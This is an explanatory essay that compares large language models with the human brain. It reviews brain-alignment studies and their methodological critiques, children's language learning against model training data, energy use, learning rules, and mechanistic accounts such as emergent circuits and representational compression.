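*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of recordings from the language network, a group of mostly left-sided brain areas that respond to language. GPT-2 XL scored close to 100% on fMRI recordings of ten people reading short passages and on electrode recordings of five people reading single sentences, but 32% on fMRI recordings of five people listening to stories. These scores are percentages of the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach given the noise in the recordings. The ceilings were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively, so even a score of 100% would leave most of the variation in the recordings unexplained.

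In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity in nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They used electrodes in the brain, which can follow speech word by word, and got good signals from 160 of them. They represented each word with a fixed vector from an older method, GloVe, and found that these vectors predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 had guessed a word wrongly, brain activity fitted the wrong guess before the word began and the word people heard afterwards.

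A result like the first one could arise without any prediction in the brain, because neighbouring words are related and activity from the last word may carry information about the next. Goldstein and colleagues therefore removed what the previous word's vector could explain, and in another test used random vectors and left out repeated word pairs. The effect remained each time. They also found that GPT-2's vectors, which change with the context, did better than GloVe's. GloVe has one vector for "shot", whether the text is about a camera, a drink or a basketball game. GPT-2's vectors significantly predicted activity at 71 electrodes in the left hemisphere where GloVe's did not.

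Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, analysed existing recordings of a much larger group, 102 people reading 400 Dutch sentences. The recordings include fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and is much faster than fMRI. The correlations for one transformer's middle layer were tiny, 0.048 for fMRI and 0.041 for MEG, but the noise ceilings were also low, at 0.060 and 0.020. The MEG correlation could exceed its ceiling because a noise ceiling is only an estimate of the upper limit.

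All these recordings come from people reading or listening to prepared material. In 2025 Goldstein and others extended the approach to everyday conversations, using a single set of vectors that covers sound, speech and language.

### Why prediction seemed to explain the match

A high score alone does not show what a model and a brain have in common. Schrimpf and colleagues therefore compared models with one another, as researchers had done for vision. In that earlier work, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted activity in the visual areas of monkeys and people more accurately. Among the 43 language models, those that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Brain scores had no such correlation with skill at other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or follows from another.

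Caucheteux and King found the same pattern by training many small transformers and testing them at 100 points during training. A network's accuracy at predicting words correlated with its brain score, at 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG.

From such results, Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that evolution and learning have optimised the brain's language system for prediction, as training optimises a model. If two systems have the same goal, and one becomes more like the other as it gets better at it, they may well have reached similar solutions. But in Caucheteux and King's study, the match with fMRI recordings was closest for networks that predicted 32% of words correctly, and weaker for the best predictors, which got 46% right.

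### Sentences from the same passage

The scores also depend on which part of the text the researchers set aside for testing. Schrimpf and colleagues chose individual sentences at random. A passage has three or four sentences, shown eight seconds apart, so the regression might train on the first, second and fourth sentences and then predict the brain's response to the third. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds earlier or later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. The regression can therefore do well by predicting a response similar to those for the neighbouring sentences, without using anything about the third sentence's words.

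*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) argued on such grounds against relying too heavily on brain scores. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Idan Blank, one of the critics, had also co-written the 2021 study.

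Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no language. It gives sentences from the same passage similar vectors, and the vectors are more similar when the sentences are closer together. Sentences from different passages get unrelated vectors. When the data were split at random into training and test sets, this baseline predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better. When whole passages or stories were held out for testing instead, the baseline scored zero because it treats every new passage as unrelated to the training passages. GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

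The stricter split also changed the comparisons between models. Among models whose vectors depend on context, Hadidi and colleagues no longer found that those better at predicting words were reliably better at predicting brain recordings. The link appeared when they added older models with one fixed vector per word, but these differ from the others in many ways. For the passages, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers roughly reversed. The early and late layers did best with the random split, and the middle layers did best with the stricter one.

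### Where a sentence is and how long it is

Holding out whole passages does not remove every simple explanation. Hadidi and colleagues made another baseline for the passages from the position of a sentence in its passage and the number of words in it. They added GloVe vectors, which give the meanings of words without any context. For the other two sets of recordings, GloVe did not improve on position and word rate (the number of words in each stretch of speech), so they left it out. The table shows how much of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained could also be explained without it:

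| Recordings | Random split: nearness in time | Stricter split: position, length and, for passages, GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | over 80% | over 85% |
| Single sentences, electrodes | over 50% | over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With the stricter split, adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels for the passages, at 4.7% of electrodes for the sentences, and nowhere for the stories.

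These results also offer a mundane explanation for a surprising 2021 finding, that an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights averaged about 51% of the noise ceiling. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained network explained. A transformer receives information about position before any training, so a regression can use it even if the rest of the network is random. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that the transformer's design might itself be somewhat brain-like. They compared the effect to an idea from early work on perceptrons, in which a random network spreads out its inputs and only a thin final layer learns.

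A simple feature can still correlate with real language processing. In the single-sentence experiment, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as people build up the meaning, so a word's position in the sentence may predict that activity because it correlates with understanding. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that small, noisy datasets put large models at a disadvantage, because a regression with 1,600 inputs can easily learn noise.

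The criticism also does not apply equally to the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had used a random split. Work with longer stories and more data often finds that models that predict words better also match brain recordings better.

### What survives stricter tests

Schrimpf and several colleagues have since adopted stricter methods. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues held out whole topics, which halved trained models' uncorrected scores on the passages. They also fed models random tokens instead of the text people had read, and the scores dropped, as expected if the match depends on the text.

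AlKhamissi and colleagues then followed eight models from the Pythia family through training on about 300 billion tokens. The match with brain recordings rose sharply after the first 128 million tokens, peaked at around 8 billion, and then levelled off or declined. It tracked the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. The link between predicting words and matching brains was strong up to about 2 billion tokens and then weakened. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models eventually predict words better than people do by using patterns that people don't use. In their reply, they therefore defend the match but give up the rule that models are more brain-like when they predict words better.

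Language models can also predict brain activity better than simple features do when there is more to predict from. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, used electrode recordings of people listening to the same podcast and tested their regressions on long unbroken segments. Language models predicted the activity much better than a combination of GloVe and features such as speech sounds, parts of speech and word frequency. A trained model also did better than an untrained one. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports significant matches for stories in Mandarin, English and French.

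There is thus good evidence that models contain information about language that helps predict brain activity. Some defenders of the comparison claim little more. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues that there is "at least some correspondence" between models and the brain's language network, but not a one-to-one match. It notes that models also learn to predict things like line breaks, which is not part of ordinary linguistic skill.

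### Prediction or useful features?

Even if the match is real and brains do predict words, prediction might not be the reason for the match. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose that a model trained to predict words has to discover features that are useful for many purposes. To continue "The cat sat", it helps to represent that a cat is an animal and that "sat" is a verb in the past tense. A brain needs the same information to understand the sentence, so its features would match the model's even if it were not trying to guess the next word.

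The pattern across layers fits this account. A model's last layers are the closest to its prediction, yet Schrimpf, Caucheteux and Hong, with their colleagues, each found the best match in earlier layers. Hong and colleagues suggest that these earlier layers contain general information about meaning and context, which the last layers narrow down to what is needed to predict the next token. In the study of three languages, a measure of how unlikely each word was according to the model also did not reproduce the rise and fall of brain scores across the layers.

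Goldstein and colleagues' finding about wrong guesses is still good evidence that brains predict words. It does not depend on ranking models by their brain scores, and Antonello and Huth's proposal does not weaken it. But it concerns what the brain does before a word, and does not explain why a model's vectors match the brain's response to the word itself.

### Larger models and models that reason

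Hong and colleagues compared models with 82 million to 70 billion weights. Larger models matched the recordings better, up to around 7 billion weights. Beyond that size the match stopped improving, even though larger models were still better at predicting the podcast's words. The podcast has only about 5,000 words, so the rarer patterns that the largest models have learned may hardly occur in it.

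Larger models also have longer vectors, from 768 numbers in the smallest of these models to 8,192 in the largest, so the regression has more numbers to predict from. When Hong and colleagues reduced every vector to 50 numbers, the larger models still did better, though all the scores fell. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 128 language-related units from each model and found that size did not reliably predict the match. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites another study in which larger models did worse at predicting fMRI recordings after a correction for vector length. The studies used different recordings, models and corrections, so they do not settle whether size itself helps. None of them suggests that making today's largest models bigger would make them much more like the language network.

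The answer may also differ between brain areas. Ismayilzada and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used fMRI recordings of 170 people thinking of unusual uses for objects. Larger models matched the recordings better in the default mode network, a group of areas linked to creativity, but not in the frontoparietal network.

Training a model to follow instructions has had mixed effects on its match with brain recordings. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one group that found a better match in the language network and another that found no improvement. Hadidi and colleagues list the positive result among those that used a random split.

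Sourati and colleagues' experiment shows why a single score for the whole brain can mislead. They made "experts" in six subjects, including reasoning, numbers and social life, by changing a model's prompt or training it further on suitable text. For each subject, they ranked all six experts by how well they predicted activity in the brain areas linked to that subject. In one test with a Llama model, the matching expert came first or second for every subject. In all 18 combinations of model, method and recordings, the matching experts' average rank was better than chance, and in 12 the result was statistically significant. Yet the whole-brain score hardly changed. Models trained to write in pirate English, or prompted to be experts on the anatomy of zebra stripes, did not produce a comparable pattern.

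The specialisation in that experiment came from prompts and example texts, so the experiment does not show how reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks affects the match. Most comparisons of reasoning models with people look at effort instead. De Varda and colleagues found that, across seven tasks, the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning predicts how long people spend on the same problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to finding the best explanation for something.

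In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that such a correlation need not have the cause that de Varda and colleagues assume. A schoolchild and a mechanical calculator both take longer over longer multiplications, even though they multiply differently. The results also provide little evidence about the language network, because people reason mostly with other brain areas.

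### From similar activity to a similar mechanism

A brain's activity and a language model's activity can be related even if the two process words differently, because both receive the same words. Similarly, a regression could predict the shadow on a sundial from the hands of a wristwatch, almost perfectly even on days not used to fit it, because both depend on the time, although a sundial has no gears and works differently from a watch.

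When Hadidi and colleagues used the stricter split, transformers that process text only from left to right did not consistently match brain recordings better than transformers that process the whole sentence at once, or than recurrent networks, which update a running state as they go through a text. These networks handle context in quite different ways, so if they all match the brain about equally well, the score cannot show which of them works like it.

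A match in the order of processing would be more informative than a single score. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that later layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 best predict later activity in Broca's area, a part of the language network. But in the largest GPT-Neo model that Hong and colleagues tested, most electrodes matched a layer in the first quarter of the model. The remaining three quarters would then have no obvious counterpart in the recordings, although the model uses them to produce its answer.

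Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, sets a stricter standard with four requirements. A model's features must predict brain activity better than demanding controls, such as the same features shifted in time. They must match different parts of the brain in the same pattern as another brain does. Removing one kind of information from the features must worsen the predictions that should depend on it. Finally, the match between model and brain must be close to the match between brains. In the first stage, 196 of 414 tests beat a simple baseline, but none of the 146 comparisons in the final analysis met the standard.

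This is a useful warning about weak controls, but Jia's standard may sometimes be too strict for the data. On one set of podcast recordings, even another listener's brain activity did not reliably pass the second test when used as a stand-in for the original listener's, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

Jia's third requirement still concerns only the predictions, since removing information from a model's features doesn't change the brain. Other experiments change the model itself. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used a method from neuroscience to find units in language models that respond more to sentences than to control material. Switching these units off damaged the models' language skills far more than switching off random ones. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026),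 these units also match the brain's language network better than random units do. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models do worse on linguistic tasks after training that removes their match with the brain.

Both experiments suggest that the model uses the features behind the match, but they do not show that the brain uses those features in the same steps. Tuckute and others tested the brain more directly in 2024, using language models to find sentences that would drive or suppress activity in people's language networks. This is a harder test than predicting responses to sentences chosen in advance, but it still tests only the link between a sentence and the brain's response.

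To compare mechanisms, researchers would need to test a claim about particular steps in a case where other steps would give a different result. Induction heads could provide such a case, since they made models expect "Dursley" where the first Harry Potter book has "Potter". If readers' brains use the same copying step, they should show more surprise at "Potter" than a model without induction heads would predict. Even that result would be indirect evidence, because readers might expect "Dursley" for another reason, such as knowing who the chapter is about.

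The most direct test would be to disrupt the proposed step in both systems and see whether they make the same mistakes. Researchers can replace "Texas" with "California" in a model and leave almost everything else unchanged, but in people they have to rely on brain injuries and on electrical stimulation during treatment for conditions such as epilepsy. Both of these affect large numbers of cells at once.

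## How do models differ from brains in parts, learning and use?

Researchers cannot yet disrupt the same step in a brain and a language model, but they can compare the two systems' parts, how much text and energy each needs, and how each learns.

### One cell against several layers

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how many layers of simple artificial units, like those in a transformer's MLP layers, are needed to imitate one neuron from the cortex, the outer part of the brain. They used a detailed computer simulation of a rat's neuron and sent random signals to its synapses, the connections through which a neuron receives input. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, called NMDA, which responds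 more strongly when neighbouring synapses are also active. When the researchers removed it from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

A "neuron" in a model is much simpler than a neuron in a brain, but the brain may not use all the extra complexity. Similarly, imitating a transistor exactly would require an elaborate model, even though a computer uses the transistor only as a switch.

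A human brain has around 86 billion neurons and very roughly 100 trillion synapses, or about 6,000 synapses for each of the 16 billion weights in Instella-MoE. Connections in the cortex run in both directions, so later areas can influence earlier ones while a person is still hearing a word. In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones until the model has produced a token.

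### How many words a child hears

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The pretraining text for the language model Instella-MoE had 7.1 trillion tokens. At about three words to every four tokens, that is roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age.

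Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train good models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the latest edition, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. A common test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

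The best model that Bazin and colleagues found scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and 96% if their answers are pooled. The model came within a few points of individual people, but the conditions favoured it. It trained partly by filling in missing words with the text on both sides visible, whereas a listener has not yet heard the rest of the sentence. The best model trained only to predict the next word scored 75% after 100 million words. Models also go through their text several times, up to ten under the current rules, while a child hears each sentence once.

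Some constructions interest linguists most because children rarely hear them, and models do worse on these. A GPT-2 network trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions, where guessing would give 50%. It scored barely above chance on the part about forming questions, and training on more text did not help.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing the models on some tasks with only a prompt, without worked examples or further training. They concluded that models trained on so little text cannot reliably learn from what is in a prompt. This fits with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, since ten passes over 100 million words come to only 1 billion words.

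Training models on text closer to a child's experience has not closed the gap between models and children. Two GPT-2 networks got the same score on the BLiMP grammar test after one trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia. Sorting the text from simple to complex has not helped consistently either. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in computationally different ways.

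That is plausible, but the difference could also lie partly in the input, because a transcript leaves out most of what a child gets from a conversation, such as gestures and the objects people are talking about. BabyLM has tracks that add pictures or corrections from a larger model, with little success so far. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models for text and pictures, and in 2025 the models that received corrections generally scored lower than those trained on text alone.

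The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because pretraining starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Pretraining may have to do some of the work of evolution as well as that of childhood. But evolution cannot have set every synapse's strength in advance, because the human genome's roughly 3 billion letters would fit into less than a gigabyte, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses.

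### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The table compares this with the energy a language model uses to answer a prompt and the energy used to train one. The prompt figure is Google's August 2025 estimate for a typical text prompt. The training figure is calculated from the chip hours Meta reported for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

| | Energy |
|---|---|
| One median text prompt to Google's Gemini app | 0.24 watt-hours |
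| A brain for one day | 480 watt-hours |
| A brain for 20 years | 3.5 megawatt-hours |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B, chips alone | about 21,600 megawatt-hours |

Training this model took about 6,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in its first 20 years. Answering a prompt took as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds, probably less time than a person would need to write the answer.

The common claim that brains are vastly more efficient is therefore true of learning, but doubtful for short answers. Meta only has to train a model once, though, because it can copy the trained weights to any number of machines, whereas every person has to learn separately. The energy figure for a prompt does not apply to long tasks, because an agent that works on a program for hours produces far more tokens and so uses far more energy per request.

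### Sending the error backwards

The software that trains a model works out how to change each weight by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and goes back through the layers. Suppose an input $x$ passes through two connections in a row, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the output should have been $t$:

$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad e = y - t$$

If the penalty is $e^2/2$, then increasing $w_1$ changes the penalty at the rate

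$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_1}\,\frac{e^2}{2} = e\,w_2\,x$$

With $e = 0.1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $x = 3$, the rate is 0.6, so the software should make $w_1$ slightly smaller.

The change to $w_1$ depends on $w_2$, which is a problem for the brain. Software can look up $w_2$, but there is no known way for the strength of one synapse to affect changes in another synapse earlier in the chain. Neurons also send signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections to carry the errors back, with strengths that always matched the first set. Software also stores every layer's activity until the error comes back, but a listener can't pause a conversation while the brain does the same. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, raised doubts of this kind in 1989.

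Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the strengths need not match. They sent the errors back through fixed random weights. If the random weight in the example were 0.5 instead of 2, the result would be 0.15, which is too small but has the right sign. A negative random weight would give the wrong sign at first, but the forward weights tend to adjust during training until the errors become useful. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz instead used a network based on predictive coding. Each connection changes according to the activity at its own two ends, and the changes come close to those of backpropagation.

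These replies show that a brain could do something similar, but not whether it does. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that the random-weight method does much worse than backpropagation at training large networks to classify photographs.

However, different learning rules don't necessarily lead to different results. The clock and pizza networks both learned by backpropagation but ended up adding in different ways, so two systems with different rules might end up with the same procedure. The rule may matter more for how much data a learner needs, though nobody has shown that it explains the 100,000-fold gap.

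### Memory that ends with the conversation

In ordinary use, nothing a person types changes a model's weights. If a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday, the model can take it into account while the message stays in the context window. In a new conversation on Tuesday, the model has no access to the message unless other software has stored it.

The context window is often compared to short-term memory, and both hold what is relevant at the moment. But people can keep only about four items in mind at once, while many current models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens and can quote from them word for word. People are much better at forming lasting memories from what they take in. Over hours and days, partly during sleep, the brain turns some experiences into lasting changes in its synapses.

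Many products now have memory tools, which save notes such as "allergic to nuts" and insert them into later prompts. This works well for facts but less well for skills, because some of what a person learns from a year of violin practice can't be written down for a beginner.

### Acting without seeing the result

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with brains using active inference, the theory that brains reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. A brain can do this by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. Someone who expects a warm room but feels cold can revise the expectation or turn up the heating.

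Kulveit and colleagues point out that language models affect the world through their text, for instance when a user carries out a plan that a model wrote, although critics often call the models passive. They think the main difference from brains is that a model mostly gets no feedback on the results of what it writes. A failed plan affects a later model's weights only if somebody writes about the failure and that model trains on the text. In 2023, a new generation of models appeared about once a year.

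They expected developers to close this loop in three ways, each faster than the last: training new models on a web that contains the old models' output, fine-tuning on conversations with users, and updating the weights continuously during use. Agents have since closed much of the loop in a different way. A coding agent runs the program it has written, reads the error message and tries again, all within seconds. The result enters the context window but doesn't change the weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights based on the results of the model's actions, but usually before release and on tasks that the developers chose. As of 2026, the main products still don't update their weights continuously.

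Kulveit and colleagues also predict that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to match their own predictions. This follows from their theory, but they offer no experiment to support it. Also, reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for correctly predicting what comes next.

### Language without reasoning

A person's language areas are largely separate from the areas that reason. Using brain scans, Evelina Fedorenko and others have found that the language network responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to sums, logic problems or computer code. Brain injuries provide stronger evidence, because they show what people can do without the language areas. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who had lost most of their grammar after damage to the left side of the brain. They could no longer reliably tell "the man killed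 the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could still subtract a larger number from a smaller one and work out sums with brackets.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and others, applied this separation to models in 2023. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is using the language to get something done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judged that models had become good at formal competence but were still inconsistent at functional competence.

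The second half of that judgement no longer describes what models can do, since a system has disproved a conjecture of Erdős, which takes more than good grammar. The distinction has held up better. Models became fluent through pretraining alone, while much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning and tools, as one would expect if reasoning takes more than learning to predict text.

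Language and reasoning occupy separate parts of the brain, but whether they do so in a model is less clear. AlKhamissi and colleagues could damage a model's language by switching off a small set of units, which suggests some separation. But a model that reasons does so by writing tokens, so it needs its language machinery at every step of a proof, whereas a person's language network stays fairly inactive while they do a sum.

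### "Knows" and "believes"

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, warns against saying too casually that a language model "knows" or "believes" something. When a model completes a sentence with "Austin", it has produced a likely continuation. A person who believes that Austin is the capital of Texas can check a map, argue with someone who disagrees, and find out she was wrong. The bare model has nothing to check its words against, and in Shanahan's view it contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

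Shanahan does not want to ban these words. People say that a watch "thinks" it is still summer time, and no one is misled. He worries that users may forget they are speaking loosely about language models, because the models converse so much like people. He also accepts that "believes" fits better once a model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras or a robot body. By that standard, the word suits a coding agent in 2026 better than it suited a chatbot in 2022, since the agent can run a test and find out that its program is wrong.

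The encyclopedia comparison also understates what the model does. An encyclopedia only stores its entry on Texas, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku used "Texas" as a step towards "Austin". "The model knows that Dallas is in Texas" is a short and fairly accurate way to describe this, and it need not imply a human-like mind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly proposes comparing models' internal structures with human understanding to find where they match and where they differ, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer to whether models understand.

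Borrowed words can also distort how people think about themselves. In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) argue that comparing brains with computers makes computers seem wiser, and minds simpler, than they are. They quote an older worry that if people and computers are both said to have beliefs, someone may conclude that a human belief is nothing more than what a computer has. They grant that a brain may literally be a computer in the mathematical sense, but reply that a gun is literally a hole-puncher and nobody should advertise it as one. Their low opinion of AI's abilities dates from the time of GPT-3, but their point about the comparison does not depend on it.

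### What models can teach linguistics

Models might seem useless for studying human language if they differ from people in so many ways. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that some critics compare models to submarines, which move under water as fish do but are of little use to a biologist studying fish.

They reply that models have already tested some old claims. In 1957 Noam Chomsky contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but neither had occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would treat them as equally unlikely. This was reasonable to expect of word counts, though neural networks do better. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer word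 "cabinet". GPT-2 gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in nearly all such sentences.

A grammatical sentence can get a lower probability than an ungrammatical one because its words are rarer. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is about 64 times lower. Experimenters therefore compare sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested. Even then, a model may be using a shortcut. Futrell and Mahowald note that simple n-gram models also do fairly well on parts of BLiMP.

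The BabyLM results suggest that neural networks learn some patterns more easily than others. From the same small amount of text, they learn much of English grammar but not how to form questions. This weakens an objection from some linguists, who argue that networks can learn to approximate almost any pattern, so it means little that they can learn English. These linguists compare networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles upon circles that could reproduce any orbit without explaining it. Results like BabyLM's can help linguists find out which patterns are easy to learn without a built-in grammar.

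Bazin and colleagues disagree with Futrell and Mahowald about how far language models refute Chomsky. Chomsky also argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without some inborn knowledge specific to language. Bazin and colleagues count Futrell and Mahowald among those who think that language models refute this argument, and reply that models trained on a child's share of words do not reach human scores. The evidence favours Bazin and colleagues here. Large models do refute the claim that no statistical learner could tell grammatical nonsense from ungrammatical nonsense. But the argument about children concerns how much a learner can get from 50 million words, and a model trained on trillions cannot settle it. The failures of small models do not prove Chomsky right either, as Bazin and colleagues acknowledge, because a better learner without inborn grammar might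 still succeed.

### Is the brain the closest of the three?

On the circuit-based view from the first section, the brain is probably the closest of the three analogies, because brains and models are both good at learning and recognising patterns. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* goes further, suggesting that they learn in nearly the same way. It cites the theory that the brain changes its synapses to get better at predicting what it will sense next, and calls this a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction.

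If the theory is right, models and brains share a goal. They would still differ in how they pursue it, given the doubts about whether brains use backpropagation and the gap in how much text each learns from. A bigram table also learns from examples, so this kind of learning does not distinguish the brain from statistics.

The brain analogy is more accurate as a claim about what learning produces. Like a brain, and unlike a table of counts, a language model develops internal features that it can use for many tasks and that no programmer wrote. Researchers study the two in similar ways, by recording activity, switching parts off and stimulating others. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) also prefers a human comparison, but to human learning rather than to the brain as an organ, and warns that no single metaphor covers everything that matters about AI.

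In other respects, the brain is the weakest of the three analogies. Pretraining minimises a standard statistical quantity, so the comparison with statistics is exact for the training goal. After training, a model is in some ways much more like software than like a brain, because a company can copy it perfectly, pause it, restore an earlier version or run thousands of identical copies at once.

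## Do other comparisons describe language models better?

Writers who are dissatisfied with all three comparisons, to statistics, programs and brains, have proposed several others. A new comparison is useful if it explains something those three don't and if evidence could count against it.

### Emergent circuits

The proposal that best matches the experiments is "emergent circuits", the specialised sub-networks mentioned in the first section. The term covers things the older comparisons treat separately. Induction heads move information between positions, the features for adding 6 and 9 store a piece of knowledge, and both affect the output by changing the probabilities of the next token. Nobody wrote these parts, so the comparison also avoids the usual objection to "program".

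These mechanisms differ greatly in how general they are. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from a view common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its aspects connect. They then sort what researchers have found inside models into three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that becomes active at mentions of the bridge in various languages and at pictures of it.
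- State-of-the-world understanding connects separate things, as when activity for the bridge leads to activity for San Francisco. It also includes keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with one procedure that produces them all.

The bridge feature affects the model's answers. When experimenters held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

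For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz use a small transformer that learned addition on a 113-hour clock. It soon memorised its training examples but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. At various points in training, the experimenters switched off either the general addition procedure or everything else. They found that the procedure had formed before the jump, so for a while the network contained both the procedure and the memorised answers. Accuracy rose while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers.

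Beckmann and Queloz argue that good and bad mechanisms keep working side by side in large models. They call this a "motley mix" and compare a model to an enormous committee whose members vary in expertise and mostly work alone. One of their examples is a valid syllogism: all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the absurd content can outweigh it, so the model is less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about fruit.

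They also cite a 2025 experiment by Merullo and others, who separated weights that matter a little for many texts from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text. This helps to explain how one model can recite a Harry Potter book and also solve problems that no book contains, which makes it hard to choose between "it memorises" and "it reasons" as a description.

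The word "circuit" helps explain a model's behaviour when researchers have traced the circuit. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, 26 attention heads in seven groups complete sentences like the earlier one about John giving Mary a drink. Researchers can describe what each group contributes and test that description by disabling the group. But this explanation covers only one sentence pattern in a model from 2019. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Saying that a model summarises a contract "with emergent circuits" adds little to saying that it learned to.

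The comparison does make one testable general claim, that the sub-networks are specialised. If removing any small part of a model damaged all its abilities about equally, "circuits" would be the wrong word. The evidence so far favours a loose kind of specialisation. Merullo's experiment could separate recitation from reasoning, but hundreds of neurons with overlapping functions contribute to arithmetic, and the same neurons may also be involved in other tasks.

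### Representational compression

A complete catalogue of circuits would not be a theory of the whole model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. Kelly makes this comparison in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) and proposes "representational compression" as a description of the whole. In ordinary compression, a model stores text efficiently. Kelly claims that a language model compresses what the text expresses, such as concepts, relations between them and patterns of argument.

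Kelly tries to explain why training for prediction produces features at all, using a principle from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of self-regulating systems. The principle, Ashby's law of requisite variety, is that a system can cope with the variety in its surroundings only if it has at least as much variety inside. Human writing contains an enormous number of distinctions, and a model that fails to represent them will predict worse. Training therefore pushes the model to develop features for them, including some that people have no ready name for, such as "the second item in a list".

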